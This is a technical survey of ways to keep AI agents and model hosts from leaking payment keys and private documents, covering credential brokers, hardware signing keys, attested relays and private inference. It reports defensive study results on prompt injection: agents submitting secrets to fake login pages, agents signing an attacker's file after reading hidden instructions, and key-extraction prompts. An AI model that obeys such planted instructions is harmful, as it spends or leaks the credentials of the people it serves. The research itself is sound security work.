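The address check protects more, because agents are poor at recognising where they are sending a secret. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models account details for fictional services and emails that linked to fake login pages. Every model submitted private information to some of the fake pages, even when the user had asked it only to sort an inbox. Agents with a real task to finish on the genuine site rarely reached it, and the best model did so without leaking anything in 27.7% of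 cases. Giving the agents a list of genuine addresses and telling them to check it reduced leaks for most models when the user had asked them to log in. A broker can make the same check by comparing two strings, so a convincing page doesn't affect the result.

This works only if the model can't choose the address that the broker checks. In Ganesan's design, the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections (the agent's runtime) reads the address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the signing component. The idea comes from passkeys, which replace passwords and have the browser, not the user, determine which site a login is for. If an invoice sends the agent to a fake bank, the agent has no key for that address, and a signature made for the fake bank won't work at the real one.

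Step 6 is harder to get right. Some services return error messages that quote the request, including the credential. A broker that looks for an exact copy of the key would miss one that the service had split or encoded, much as the simple filter did in Xia and Park's tests. It is safer to use services that never repeat credentials, but the company may not know which ones they are until one fails.

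Logging in can also produce a new secret. Many services accept a long-term credential once and return a session token, which works for an hour or a day without further proof of identity. If the broker passes that token to the agent, it goes into the transcript, and the model's host can use it from anywhere until it expires. Jin and colleagues therefore treat a reusable session token as equivalent to the secret itself, and aim to keep both from the agent. Ganesan proposes using the existing DPoP standard to bind each token to a key that the agent doesn't have, so that a copied token would be useless on its own. However, the service has to support such tokens, and MCP's standard login system issues ordinary tokens by default.

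### What tests of two brokers found

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker sold by their employer, Corvic AI. The agent's code runs in an isolated sandbox, where it gets a list of the services it may use but no credentials for them. On September 27, 2026, the researchers used their own account to run 16 checks from inside the sandbox, and all 16 gave the result they had specified beforehand.

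One check showed that the vault worked. The test code asked GitHub for the logged-in user's details without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned them, so the vault must have added one. In most of the other checks, the researchers looked for exposed credentials. They searched 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations, and sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive. They also called OpenAI's API to see whether the vault would attach GitHub's credential to a request to another company. They found no credential in any of these checks.

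A second connection failed because FRED, an economic database, rejected the call. The vault had put the key in the request header instead of the web address, where FRED requires it. Nothing leaked, and the researchers scored the failure separately from the security checks, but it shows that a broker can store a key safely and still use it incorrectly.

These results are good evidence that the sandbox contained no obvious copy of a credential that day. The researchers did not test what happens when an approved site redirects a request elsewhere, or when an attacker controls one. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored keys, how it separates customers, or what Corvic's administrators can read. No test from inside the sandbox could have answered the last question, for the same reason that a client can't distinguish H from H′.

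Kenney and colleagues don't claim that their vault solves the problem of misuse. A key that can empty an account can still do so when a vault attaches it. They scored several risks before and after adding the vault, on a scale that runs to 25. In their judgment, the risk from pasted secrets falls from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15.

Jin and colleagues built a prototype of CapSeal and used scripted tests with fixed prompts to compare it with two setups that gave the agent its secrets directly. Prompts designed to extract an API key for a web service succeeded every time against both of those setups and never against CapSeal, whose agent had no key to reveal.

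The arrangements did not differ in the other security comparisons. None leaked a key over SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, and none allowed an unauthorised action over the web or SSH. CapSeal's policy checks may well prevent misuse, but these tests can't show it, because no misuse occurred even without them. The prototype completed every legitimate request and added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

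The paper also describes running the broker in a TEE, but the researchers did not test this. Their prototype omits hardware-backed storage, and they assume that no attacker has administrator access to the machine. The tests therefore provide evidence that CapSeal protects against a manipulated agent, but not that it protects against the administrator of the broker's machine.

### Keys that sign without leaving the hardware

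Sambrook and Sovio tried tier 3 with agents that sign documents and code. The signing key is meant to stay in a hardware security module or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip built into many computers. The hardware generates the key and gives the computer only finished signatures, so neither a hidden instruction nor a copy of the computer's memory can reveal the key. They ran their main tests on a program that imitates this hardware, but also confirmed that the system runs on a real TPM.

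The hardware can't check whether a request is legitimate. It signs whatever arrives through a valid session. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it. To measure this, Sambrook and Sovio kept the key in the keystore, turned off all their other protections, and hid instructions in material that the agents read. Across three models, the agents signed the attacker's file in 18 of 108 trials.

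With the other protections on, the attacks never succeeded. The paper's main result, a fall in the attack success rate from 18.1% to zero in 144 trials, also includes 36 attempts to steal a key. Eight of these succeeded when the key was in an ordinary file, and none when it was in the keystore. A fourth model followed only one hidden instruction in 48 trials without any protection, so the researchers left it out of the total.

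The most important protection for signing was a simple hash comparison. Before the agent reads anything, the person in charge registers a hash of the document to be signed. If the agent submits a document with a different hash, the system refuses to sign it, whatever reason the agent gives. The agent can't change the registered hash because its tools don't include the command that sets it.

Sambrook and Sovio suggest that the same approach could work for payments, but they did not test it. The company would register the amount and recipient before the agent opened the invoice, perhaps from a purchase order, so a fraudulent invoice could not change either. But the company often learns the amount from the invoice, and an agent that handles a whole inbox may deal with suppliers nobody listed in advance.

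In such cases the system asks a person. It also uses a language model to compare each request with what the user originally asked for, but this check was easy to fool. When the user had asked for a signature on contract.txt and the attacker substituted appendix_b.txt, the attack never succeeded in 60 trials with this check alone. When the attacker named the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt, the model never blocked it in another 60 trials. An attacker can choose any file name, so the system's security can't depend on this check, and the researchers say it doesn't.

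Their results show little about how well the human check works. In the attack trials, nobody answered the approval requests, and the system treated silence as refusal. In the trials with legitimate tasks, the test software approved requests automatically. Real employees who see many requests may start approving them without reading them, a risk that both Sambrook and Sovio and Ganesan acknowledge.

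The company also has to make sure the agent can't reach the hardware by another route. Standard programming tools can use a key in a TPM directly, so an agent that can run commands on a machine set up this way can get signatures without passing any of the checks. Sambrook and Sovio therefore recommend separate keys for people and agents.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would combine hardware keys with limits that a person signs. Each agent would have a separate key for each service, and a person would use a passkey to sign a mandate listing the permitted actions and an expiry date. For each risky action, the authenticator would send a summary to the person's phone for approval, which would cover only that action. A payment mandate might let the agent pay known suppliers but require approval for new ones.

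Ganesan has not built the system and has no measurements. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents, including the Nx thefts, and contained the other two. Ganesan also identifies a weakness on ordinary laptops, whose operating systems usually can't prove which program is requesting a signature. Someone with administrator access could therefore get the hardware to sign, even though they couldn't copy the key.

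### Who runs the broker

These designs protect the key from the agent, but they rely on the broker's operator being trustworthy. Whether the model's host has the key depends on who runs the broker.

Suppose the company runs the broker on its own machine and the model runs on a provider's servers. The provider receives the agent's requests and the replies to them, but never the key. The company no longer needs to know whether the provider resembles H or H′, since neither has a key to copy. The assurance comes from the key's history, as it does for a random key that never left the company's device. It holds whatever the provider does, as long as the provider has never had the key, the agent can't read the broker's memory or files, and no reply contains the key.

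The provider can still try to spend the money. It writes the messages the agent's software treats as the model's decisions, and the broker can't distinguish payment requests from the model from those the provider made up. The company's spending caps, list of suppliers and approval rules therefore have to be strict enough to limit the damage from a dishonest provider as well as a manipulated model.

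Companies can already buy or build such brokers. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) that runs outside the agent's sandbox and adds stored keys to requests for particular sites. Programs in the sandbox get only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed". NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* describes a similar setup for the key the agent uses to access the model. The software removes any credential the agent supplies and adds the real one outside the agent's process.

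Running the broker on a rented server adds another host that might read the keys. Maiti proposes an architecture in which a helper program beside each agent keeps the agent's credentials and forwards requests to approved services. Maiti's agents ran on Google's cloud and used Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's. With the helper in place, Amazon wouldn't need to see the agents' GitHub or Slack credentials to run the model, but Google could read them from memory unless the helper ran in a TEE.

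If one provider runs the model, the agent's tools and the vault together, the customer again has to rely on the provider's promise. The provider must decrypt the key to attach it to requests, so the vault may protect the key from a fraudulent invoice but not from the provider. An honest provider can also lose keys. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to customers' stored secrets and advised them to replace their credentials. Canary thefts have shown that a provider may not notice an intruder.

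### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the cloud coding agent Codex makes a customer's secrets available only to the setup scripts that prepare the workspace, and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password needed only to download private software, but not for the payment key, which the agent needs later. The company could put the payment key in an ordinary environment variable, but that stays available throughout the task, so the key would be at tier 1.

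A secret can also survive deletion if the setup script writes it to a file. Codex saves the workspace after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours, and on business accounts all users of the environment share the saved copy. Codex removes the secret from the environment, but OpenAI doesn't say that it searches for copies in files. Even if the script leaves no copy, OpenAI's servers decrypt the secret for each task.

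OpenAI offers developers who build their own agents a vault that works as a tier 2 broker. In a sandbox on OpenAI's servers, the variable for an API key holds a placeholder, so printing it doesn't reveal the key. When code in the sandbox sends a request to an approved site, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key.

A placeholder won't work for the payment key, because a program can't use it to compute a valid signature. For signing, OpenAI tells developers to keep the credential in their own application and let the model request the operation through a function tool, a function that the developer's software runs. The company would then run its own broker and never send the payment key to OpenAI.

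OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends that customers who run their own sandboxes use a broker outside the sandbox, because code written by the agent can read any secret placed inside. One key stays inside because the sandbox needs it to connect to OpenAI. That key can't authorise anything else, so a thief would gain little from it.

Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs agents on Anthropic's servers and also uses placeholders. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the service replaces them with the real keys as a request leaves the sandbox, and that the customer can limit each key to particular sites. Signing fails here too. Anthropic also uses tokens from the vault to connect agents to MCP servers, and renews tokens that expire, both of which require it to have the tokens.

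By default, the service replaces placeholders in the body of a request as well as in its header, which could expose the real key to the agent. Suppose a malicious document tells the agent to save the placeholder as a note on an approved site. The service would insert the real key into the outgoing note. Because the service doesn't change incoming text, the agent would see the key when it reopened the note. Anthropic acknowledges that the body is the more exposed part of a request and lets customers restrict replacement to the header, which would prevent this attack.

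Session tokens are a problem for the same reason. If an agent's program uses a stored secret to log in and gets a session token back, the token arrives in the sandbox unaltered. Anthropic advises customers to log in themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Otherwise, the token may end up in the session's transcript, which Anthropic keeps until the customer deletes it. Zero data retention is available for Managed Agents only if the customer hosts the sandbox.

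If a company suspects a key has been stolen, it has to cancel the credential with the service that issued it and stop any session that is already running. OpenAI points out that deleting the key from a vault does neither.

Customers can also host the sandbox themselves and run a proxy that replaces the placeholders, so the real keys need never go to Anthropic. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a version in which the cloud company Vercel hosts the sandbox and adds the credentials at its firewall. Anthropic wouldn't need the keys then either, but Vercel would have them, and the customer would be relying on Vercel's promise instead.

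Even a company that runs its own broker gives the model's host a good deal of other information. The agent has to read invoices to decide what to pay, so the host sees suppliers' names, amounts and bank details in plain text. A broker can withhold a key because the model never needs to read it, but it can't withhold a private document that the model has to work on.

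## An attested relay in front of an unattested model

Other machines may read a private document on its way to the model's host. If the company buys access through a router, the router's operator can read every document, and the studies with planted credentials caught several routers misusing what they read. Xie and colleagues built AEGIS, an attested relay designed to route documents without letting the operator read them. The provider sees an ordinary request and doesn't have to change its service.

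An ordinary router can read requests because it decrypts what the client sends and encrypts it again for the provider. In AEGIS, a small program inside an AWS Nitro enclave does the decryption and re-encryption. The operator's host handles everything else, including customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account for each request.

### One request through AEGIS

The operator publishes the program's source code and records the program's measurement in a public, append-only log. The company reviews the code, builds it, and checks that the build's measurement matches the one in the log. It then gives that measurement to the sidecar, a small program that runs next to the company's agent and handles its connection to the router. Because every customer can see the log, the operator can't show the company a version that it hides from everyone else.

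Suppose the agent now wants the model to compare an invoice with a contract.

1. The sidecar sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns a quote that covers the nonce and a hash of the certificate for its encrypted connection.
2. The sidecar checks the quote against the measurement it has stored. If the check fails, it sends nothing. If the check passes, it sends the request body, which contains the instructions, the invoice and the contract, along with the credential that identifies the company to the router.
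3. The enclave decrypts the request. It gives the host the company's router credential and a few labels, such as the name of the model, but none of the body.
4. The host confirms that the company is a customer and chooses one of the operator's accounts with a provider. It returns the name of the provider, the name of a destination and the key for that account.
5. The enclave looks up the destination in a list that forms part of the measured program, and rejects any name that isn't there. It then connects to the provider, checks the provider's certificate, and sends the body unchanged with the account's key.
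6. As the reply arrives, the enclave encrypts each piece for the client. Afterwards it reports the number of tokens, the time taken and the outcome to the host, which uses the token count for billing.

The host carries all the enclave's network traffic, so it can delay or drop a request. It can also divert the connection to a machine of its own, but the enclave won't send anything to a machine that lacks a certificate in the provider's name. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised certificate authority could issue a false certificate.

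The enclave never edits or translates the body, whereas some other attested gateways convert requests from one provider's format to another's. Copying the text unchanged takes less code, so the customer has less to check.

### What the operator can still learn

Xie and colleagues define confidentiality as a guessing game. The host chooses two request bodies, *b*₀ and *b*₁. The client picks one at random by setting β to 0 or 1, and sends *b*<sub>β</sub> through AEGIS. The host watches everything it can normally see and makes a guess, β′. A blind guess is right half the time, so the definition limits how much better the host can do:

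|Pr(β′ = β) − ½| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, which determines the length of the encryption keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that quickly becomes tiny as λ grows.

The host may choose only pairs with the same leakage, *L*(*b*₀) = *L*(*b*₁). The leakage is everything the design openly lets the host see, including the lengths of the request and the reply, their timing, the sizes of the encrypted pieces, the account and provider, and the number of tokens. If two requests differ in any of these, the host can distinguish them without decrypting anything, and the definition doesn't apply.

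For example, "Pay Acme $500" and "Pay Acme $900" have the same length. If the replies also match in length, timing and token count, the host can't tell which request the company sent. "Pay Acme $12,000" is three characters longer, so a host that knows the rest of the message can tell that the amount is larger. The length of a reply can reveal even more. If the agent asks whether an invoice matches a contract, "Yes" takes a token or two, while an explanation of a discrepancy may take hundreds. The host can guess the answer from the token count on its billing report.

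Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much an observer could learn from such patterns. They sent 60 prompts in six categories, including summaries and code, to ten fairly small models, and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. A classifier identified the category 51.7% of the time from the requests alone and 67.4% of the time from the replies alone, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The median request was 77.5 bytes in one category and 1,388 bytes in another. The classifier only had to choose among six categories and had trained on labelled examples of each, which is easier than working out what an unknown customer is doing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes classifiers that pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from background traffic, a task closer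 to surveillance.

Xie and colleagues go further and concede that an observer can sometimes reconstruct the text of a reply from the sizes and timing of its pieces. A router's operator can do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper, because it can send text through the same provider accounts and learn what patterns result. The enclave could add padding to disguise the sizes, and the operator couldn't turn this off without changing the measurement, but the prototype has no padding.

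A payment key in the request is much safer from this kind of analysis than a conversation is. Keys of one type have the same length. Their token counts may vary slightly, but this hardly narrows down the 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

Xie and colleagues also prove that a host can't do noticeably better than the definition allows unless it breaks the TEE's isolation, makes the program run incorrectly, forges a quote, or breaks the encryption on one of the two connections. The proof assumes that the program itself gives the host nothing beyond *L*. They support that assumption with tests and code review, and leave a machine-checked proof for future work. They also exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer the enclave's contents from the processor's behaviour.

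### What the tests found

The researchers tested AEGIS against the four kinds of attack from the earlier study of malicious routers. A router can rewrite a command in the model's reply, replace a software package's name with that of a malicious lookalike, do either of these only when a chosen trigger appears, or look for credentials in requests. All four attacks worked against an ordinary router and none worked against AEGIS. This result was expected from the design, because each attack requires the host to read the text. The tests add evidence that the implementation has no obvious gap. For example, the researchers captured the traffic crossing the host during a live reply and found only ciphertext.

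The part of the program that handles customers' text has 851 lines of code. By a broader count it has 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source alternative. The customer also has to trust the enclave toolkit, the base image and the tools that build the program, but other projects use them too, so many people can review them.

Xie and colleagues tested whether a customer could realistically audit the code by planting ten violations of its security rules in a small test version. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. Neither reported a problem in the clean version. One of the violations Codex missed was a mismatch in a destination's address, which matters because the fixed list of destinations keeps the operator from redirecting requests. The pilot suggests that a coding agent can catch ordinary mistakes in a program this short. It's weaker evidence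 about deliberate back doors, because a dishonest operator could test different versions on the same agents and publish one they miss.

The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. About 2 milliseconds of this came from the enclave and the sidecar's checks, and the rest came from relaying the request. Large requests were delayed more, by 183 milliseconds at 4 megabytes. The researchers measured these delays with a local stand-in for the provider. Requests to real providers took about a second, so few users would notice the difference.

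### The last hop

The relay in AEGIS stops the router's operator from reading the request, but AEGIS assumes that the provider hosting the model is honest. The provider still receives the whole request in plain text, including any payment key in it.

The quote doesn't help here because it describes only the relay. It would be the same whether the relay sat in front of H or H′, so the company still couldn't distinguish them.

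More than one company may also be able to read a request after it leaves the relay. Xie and colleagues ran AEGIS with OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter. OpenRouter forwards each request to a company it chooses to run the model, and both companies can read the request.

Even honest providers usually store what they receive for a while. OpenAI says it keeps its abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Anthropic is offering some eligible customers zero retention for a limited time. Axios reported that Anthropic keeps the data because some misuse shows only across several requests. OpenAI gives the same reason.

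In AEGIS, the operator owns the provider accounts, so the company also depends on the retention terms the operator has arranged. The host picks the account for each request and could pick one without zero-retention terms.

Owning the account may give the operator a way to bypass the enclave. OpenAI saves responses from its main interface for 30 days by default, and the account's owner can view them in a dashboard or retrieve them with the account's key. A developer can also continue a saved conversation by giving its identifier, so an operator might be able to ask the model to repeat what the client had sent. AEGIS supports this interface, and Xie and colleagues don't discuss the problem. The company can prevent it by including an instruction in the request body not to store the response. The host can't remove that instruction because the enclave forwards the body unchanged.

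Shared accounts create another leak at the provider. When a provider uses its prompt cache, it tells the customer how many input tokens were cached. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed that this count can reveal what another customer has sent. In the paper's basic test, one customer of a router sends a long random text, and then a second customer sends the same text. If the second customer's reply shows cached tokens, the two share a cache. The first customer then resends the text to confirm that it's still cached, and the second sends a new text to confirm that the count isn't always positive. When customers shared a provider credential, all five open-source gateways tested leaked this way with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

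The same test would let AEGIS's operator check whether a customer had recently sent a particular contract, if the operator could reproduce the prompt exactly from the beginning. Encrypting the traffic through the router wouldn't prevent this, because the cache belongs to the provider. The confidentiality definition doesn't rule it out either, because it treats the provider as a fixed function whose reply to one customer doesn't depend on what another has sent.

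### Keeping the provider key from the operator

Some of these problems go away if the company has its own account with the provider and the operator never gets the account's key. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, built a gateway that allows this. The account's owner uses key release to send the provider key to the program in the enclave, in an encrypted envelope that the operator's software delivers but can't open. The program tests the key with the provider and then keeps it only in memory. If the program restarts, it has new encryption keys and no provider key, so the owner has to check a new quote and send another envelope.

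The company then controls the account's retention settings, and the operator can't log in to read saved responses. But if the operator owns the account, the envelope doesn't keep the key from the operator, who already had it.

The gateway also gives the company more control over where its requests go. With each request, the company sends a contract that lists the permitted providers, models and addresses, and the conditions for switching between them. For example, it might allow provider B only after provider A has timed out. The program enforces the contract and signs a receipt that records each attempt, the tokens used and the charge. The receipt would expose a gateway that secretly switched providers, but it wouldn't have exposed Novita's routing error, because it doesn't cover what a provider does with a request after the gateway sends it.

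Wang and Tian tested the separation with canaries. They put a different marker in the prompt, the response and the provider key, then searched all the data that the operator's side could capture. They found all three markers with an ordinary gateway and none with their own. This is stronger evidence than an untriggered canary on a remote host, because the researchers could search the data themselves instead of waiting for a thief to use it. The search could still have missed an encoded copy, since it looked for exact markers, and it covered only the operator's side. A search of the provider's servers would have found all three markers, because the provider needs the prompt and the key to do its work and writes the response.

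The receipts leak information about requests that AEGIS keeps from its host. Each receipt contains a hash of the request, and the operator stores the receipts. An observer who knows everything in a payment request except the amount can hash the request with each plausible amount and see which hash matches. A random payment key in the request would still be safe from guessing. If AEGIS's leakage *L* included such a hash, two different requests would practically never have the same leakage, and its definition of confidentiality would guarantee nothing. Wang and Tian acknowledge the leak and claim only that the encrypted connections reveal nothing beyond the receipts and other visible data.

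The gateway completed 30 live requests from an enclave on AWS. Wang and Tian also measured an added delay of 0.442 milliseconds, but on a single computer without an enclave, so this figure isn't comparable with AEGIS's.

Other designs hide different things but don't change the last hop, to the model provider. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes the gateway whose code Xie and colleagues compared with theirs. The gateway sends each request through two operators. The first sees the customer's internet address but not the text, and the second runs an enclave that reads the text but doesn't learn the address. The documentation says the model provider can see the prompt and the reply, so an invoice with the company's name on it would still identify the company.

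*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a router prove that it followed its rules without revealing its private data. The customer can verify that the router chose an eligible model and added only approved text, and the provider signs its reply so that the customer can check that nobody has changed it. This protects against tampering, but the router still reads every request, and the design again assumes that providers are honest.

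Xie and colleagues suggest that running the next machine in a TEE too would extend the protection. The relay could then require a quote from that machine and pass on ciphertext that the relay couldn't read. Their prototype doesn't do this, and an ordinary model provider can't supply such a quote.

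## Private inference, where the model itself runs on attested hardware

Some model providers can supply such a quote because they run the model in a TEE. The industry calls this private inference (inference means running a trained model to answer a request). It lets the company send an invoice and a contract to a model on someone else's server in a way that the server's administrator can't read.

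With such a provider, the company can distinguish H from H′. A host that copies the TEE's memory gets ciphertext. If the host changes the program to save each prompt, the measurement changes too, so the check fails and the company sends nothing. This works only if the measurement covers everything that handles the text and somebody competent has read the code. In the autumn of 2026, intruders got into two providers of private inference without needing to break the processor's protection.

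### How a prompt reaches the model

Large models run mainly on GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. Most earlier TEEs covered only the CPU, so the text would have lost its protection on the way to the GPU. Newer systems pair a confidential virtual machine (a whole virtual machine inside a TEE) with a GPU in confidential mode. The two encrypt the data passing between them, and the host shouldn't be able to read the memory of either.

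Both the CPU and the GPU need attestation, because a quote from the CPU alone might describe the right program without showing that its GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and a report from the GPU alone wouldn't identify the program that sends it data. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and the GPU uses it to sign a report on its state. NVIDIA's attestation service checks that report and the CPU's measurements against a list of known good values.

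Details vary between providers, but a request goes roughly as follows.

1. The confidential virtual machine starts, and the CPU measures it. The GPU's signed report goes through its own check before the GPU receives anything secret.
2. The client checks the evidence, much as the company did before releasing its payment key, and compares the measurement with the hash it expects from the provider's published source code. It now has a public key that belongs to the program in the virtual machine.
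3. The client encrypts the prompt to that key and sends it. The provider's ordinary servers pass on ciphertext.
4. A proxy inside the virtual machine decrypts the prompt and gives it to the model server, which runs the model on the GPU.
5. The proxy encrypts the reply to a key that the client supplied.

The same hardware can also protect the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner who sends the prompts, and the service provider whose machines run the model. A model owner that rents servers can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after the virtual machine has passed its checks.

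But these parties need different evidence. A model owner who wrote the program in the TEE already knows what it does, but the company doesn't, and it may want to keep its documents from the model owner as well as from the cloud company. If the program's source is secret, the company learns from the quote only that the model owner's chosen program is running, and that program could be saving every prompt.

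### Why not compute on encrypted data?

In principle, a host can run a model without ever decrypting the prompt. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with ciphertext, so that decrypting the result gives the same answer as an ordinary calculation:

Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the prompt and *f* is the model. Only the client has the decryption key, so H′ could keep every request forever without learning anything from the contents. The client would have to trust the mathematics of the encryption rather than a chip's manufacturer.

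Homomorphic encryption is slow. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, put its overhead at up to 10,000 times and considered it infeasible for language models. It has since become feasible for small ones. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system that processes a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. It is 4.51 times as fast as an earlier method that took 1,652 seconds, so it takes about six minutes.

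On November 30, 2026, the start-up Belfort released Bel-0, which runs a model of the same size on eight newer GPUs. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that it starts to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, citing *WIRED*, reports that Bel-0 costs more than 600 times as much as an ordinary model and runs at a seventieth of the speed. Creating a user's keys takes an hour, so everyone who tries the public demonstration shares one key, which Belfort stores. Belfort can therefore read those conversations, and it tells people to use only test data.

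Companies that need a leading model can't yet use this method, because such models are far larger. Chrapek and colleagues point out that the encryption also doesn't prove that the host ran the right model.

A TEE decrypts the text before the model works on it, so the model loses little speed. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. The loss on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs was 4–8%, and it shrank as the GPU handled more text at once. The loss was larger when a model was spread over two CPUs, at 12–24% with TDX, partly because the hardware has to encrypt everything that passes between them.

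NVIDIA tested a much larger model, a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, on its newer B300 hardware. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. NVIDIA sells the hardware and has an interest in a low figure, but the university researchers' results for the older GPU are similar. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting transfers and from starting each piece of work on the GPU, so a workload of many small tasks slows down more than one of a few large tasks.

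### Who offers it

Private inference is in commercial use, but mostly at smaller providers. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers together handle 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter processes each day.

Phala and NEAR AI run openly available models in TEEs and publish source code that customers can compare with the attestation evidence. Phala's *Private Inference* describes client software that requests a quote with a fresh nonce and checks it on the customer's computer before sending a prompt. Customers can also restrict the client to program versions they have already accepted. An independent open-source tool, teep, also checks evidence on the customer's computer and lists the checks that failed. It supports both companies and several others, including Venice, which resells access to models in other companies' TEEs.

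Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on September 16, 2026, at no extra charge. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel or AMD CPUs. Cohere says that every inference returns an attestation report, and it registers the approved hardware and software values with an Intel service that checks the virtual machine at startup (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

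Cohere plans to publish its full serving software but had not done so at launch, so customers could confirm that the approved version was running but could not read it. Kerner found it unclear whether this check happens for every request or only at the start. An attestation report that arrives with the answer would come too late to protect the prompt.

OpenAI's Private Inference is still in alpha. OpenAI presented it on September 29, 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25 that a small group of business customers had begun testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises "attested confidential environments" whose security others can verify. OpenAI hasn't given a date for general release or, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), published a price. It also hasn't disclosed the technical implementation, according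 to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether customers will be able to compare a measurement with source code or will have to accept an auditor's word.

OpenAI is pairing the service with its system for detecting misuse without keeping prompts. The customer gets the full alerts, while OpenAI sees only each alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. But each alert carries information about a prompt out of the protected environment, so an auditor would want to know exactly what can trigger one. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges of such designs.

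Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference but, unlike OpenAI, hasn't announced a customer test. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which 凤凰网 compares with OpenAI's product, keep stored data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys, but they don't hide a prompt from the machine that processes it.

Consumers may already be using private inference without choosing a special provider. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as running versions in production. Meta's version summarises WhatsApp messages, which Meta's other servers can't read. Google has announced a confidential version of its AI chip, the TPU 8tx, but TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that important security details remain unpublished.

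| Service | Status in early December 2026 | What customers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Phala and NEAR AI | In use | Hardware evidence, against published source code |
| Venice | In use, through other companies' TEEs | Evidence from some of the machines that handle the prompt |
| Cohere Model Vault | In use | Hardware evidence, but no full source code at launch |
| WhatsApp's AI features | In use | The app checks the evidence, but outsiders can't fully reproduce the software |
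| OpenAI Private Inference | Limited alpha test | Not publicly specified |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced | Not publicly specified |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Published paper | No service to check |

A service's label isn't enough to show that its inference is private. *Is private inference real yet?*, a table of tests that Miller publishes as amiller, includes several Venice models whose names mark them as end-to-end encrypted. Requests to two of them timed out, and a third had no attestation to retrieve. The table also comes with a list of reasons why a model that passes the tests may still not be private from end to end.

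### What to check after the signature

A valid attestation quote doesn't show that the program is safe, so Miller looks for places where the host could change what runs, or what it can connect to, without changing the attestation. Such gaps have turned up in the program's build, its settings, and the servers in front of it.

The company should first check that the published source code produces the measured program. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, traced Venice's requests and found a gateway that Phala ran in a TEE. The gateway built its code each time it started and kept some of the material in a persistent cache, so the measurement didn't identify one finished program whose exact code an auditor could read. The gateway was also running a development version of dstack, the open-source software that several of these providers use to run programs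 in TEEs.

Settings can change what a program does as much as its code can. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a configuration file that Meta's system loaded after the hardware had taken the measurement. An insider could have used one line in that file to load malicious code that could send every message to a secret server, and the quote would have stayed valid. The auditors found a similar gap in the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have used them to describe a fake device and give it access to the protected memory.

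Meta fixed both problems before launch by restricting the settings allowed in the file and verifying the hardware tables at start-up. The auditors reported 28 issues, including eight of high severity. Meta fully resolved 16, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. One of the 20 issues that it fully or partly resolved concerned the version of AMD's firmware. The system had accepted the version number that the firmware reported, which compromised firmware could falsify, instead of using the reliable one in AMD's signed certificate.

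When the provider updates its software, the measurement changes. A client that accepts any new value the provider announces is trusting the provider again. Public logs record which versions ran and when, so a provider can't run a bad version for a day and then deny it. But someone still has to read each version. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July 2026, dozens in all.

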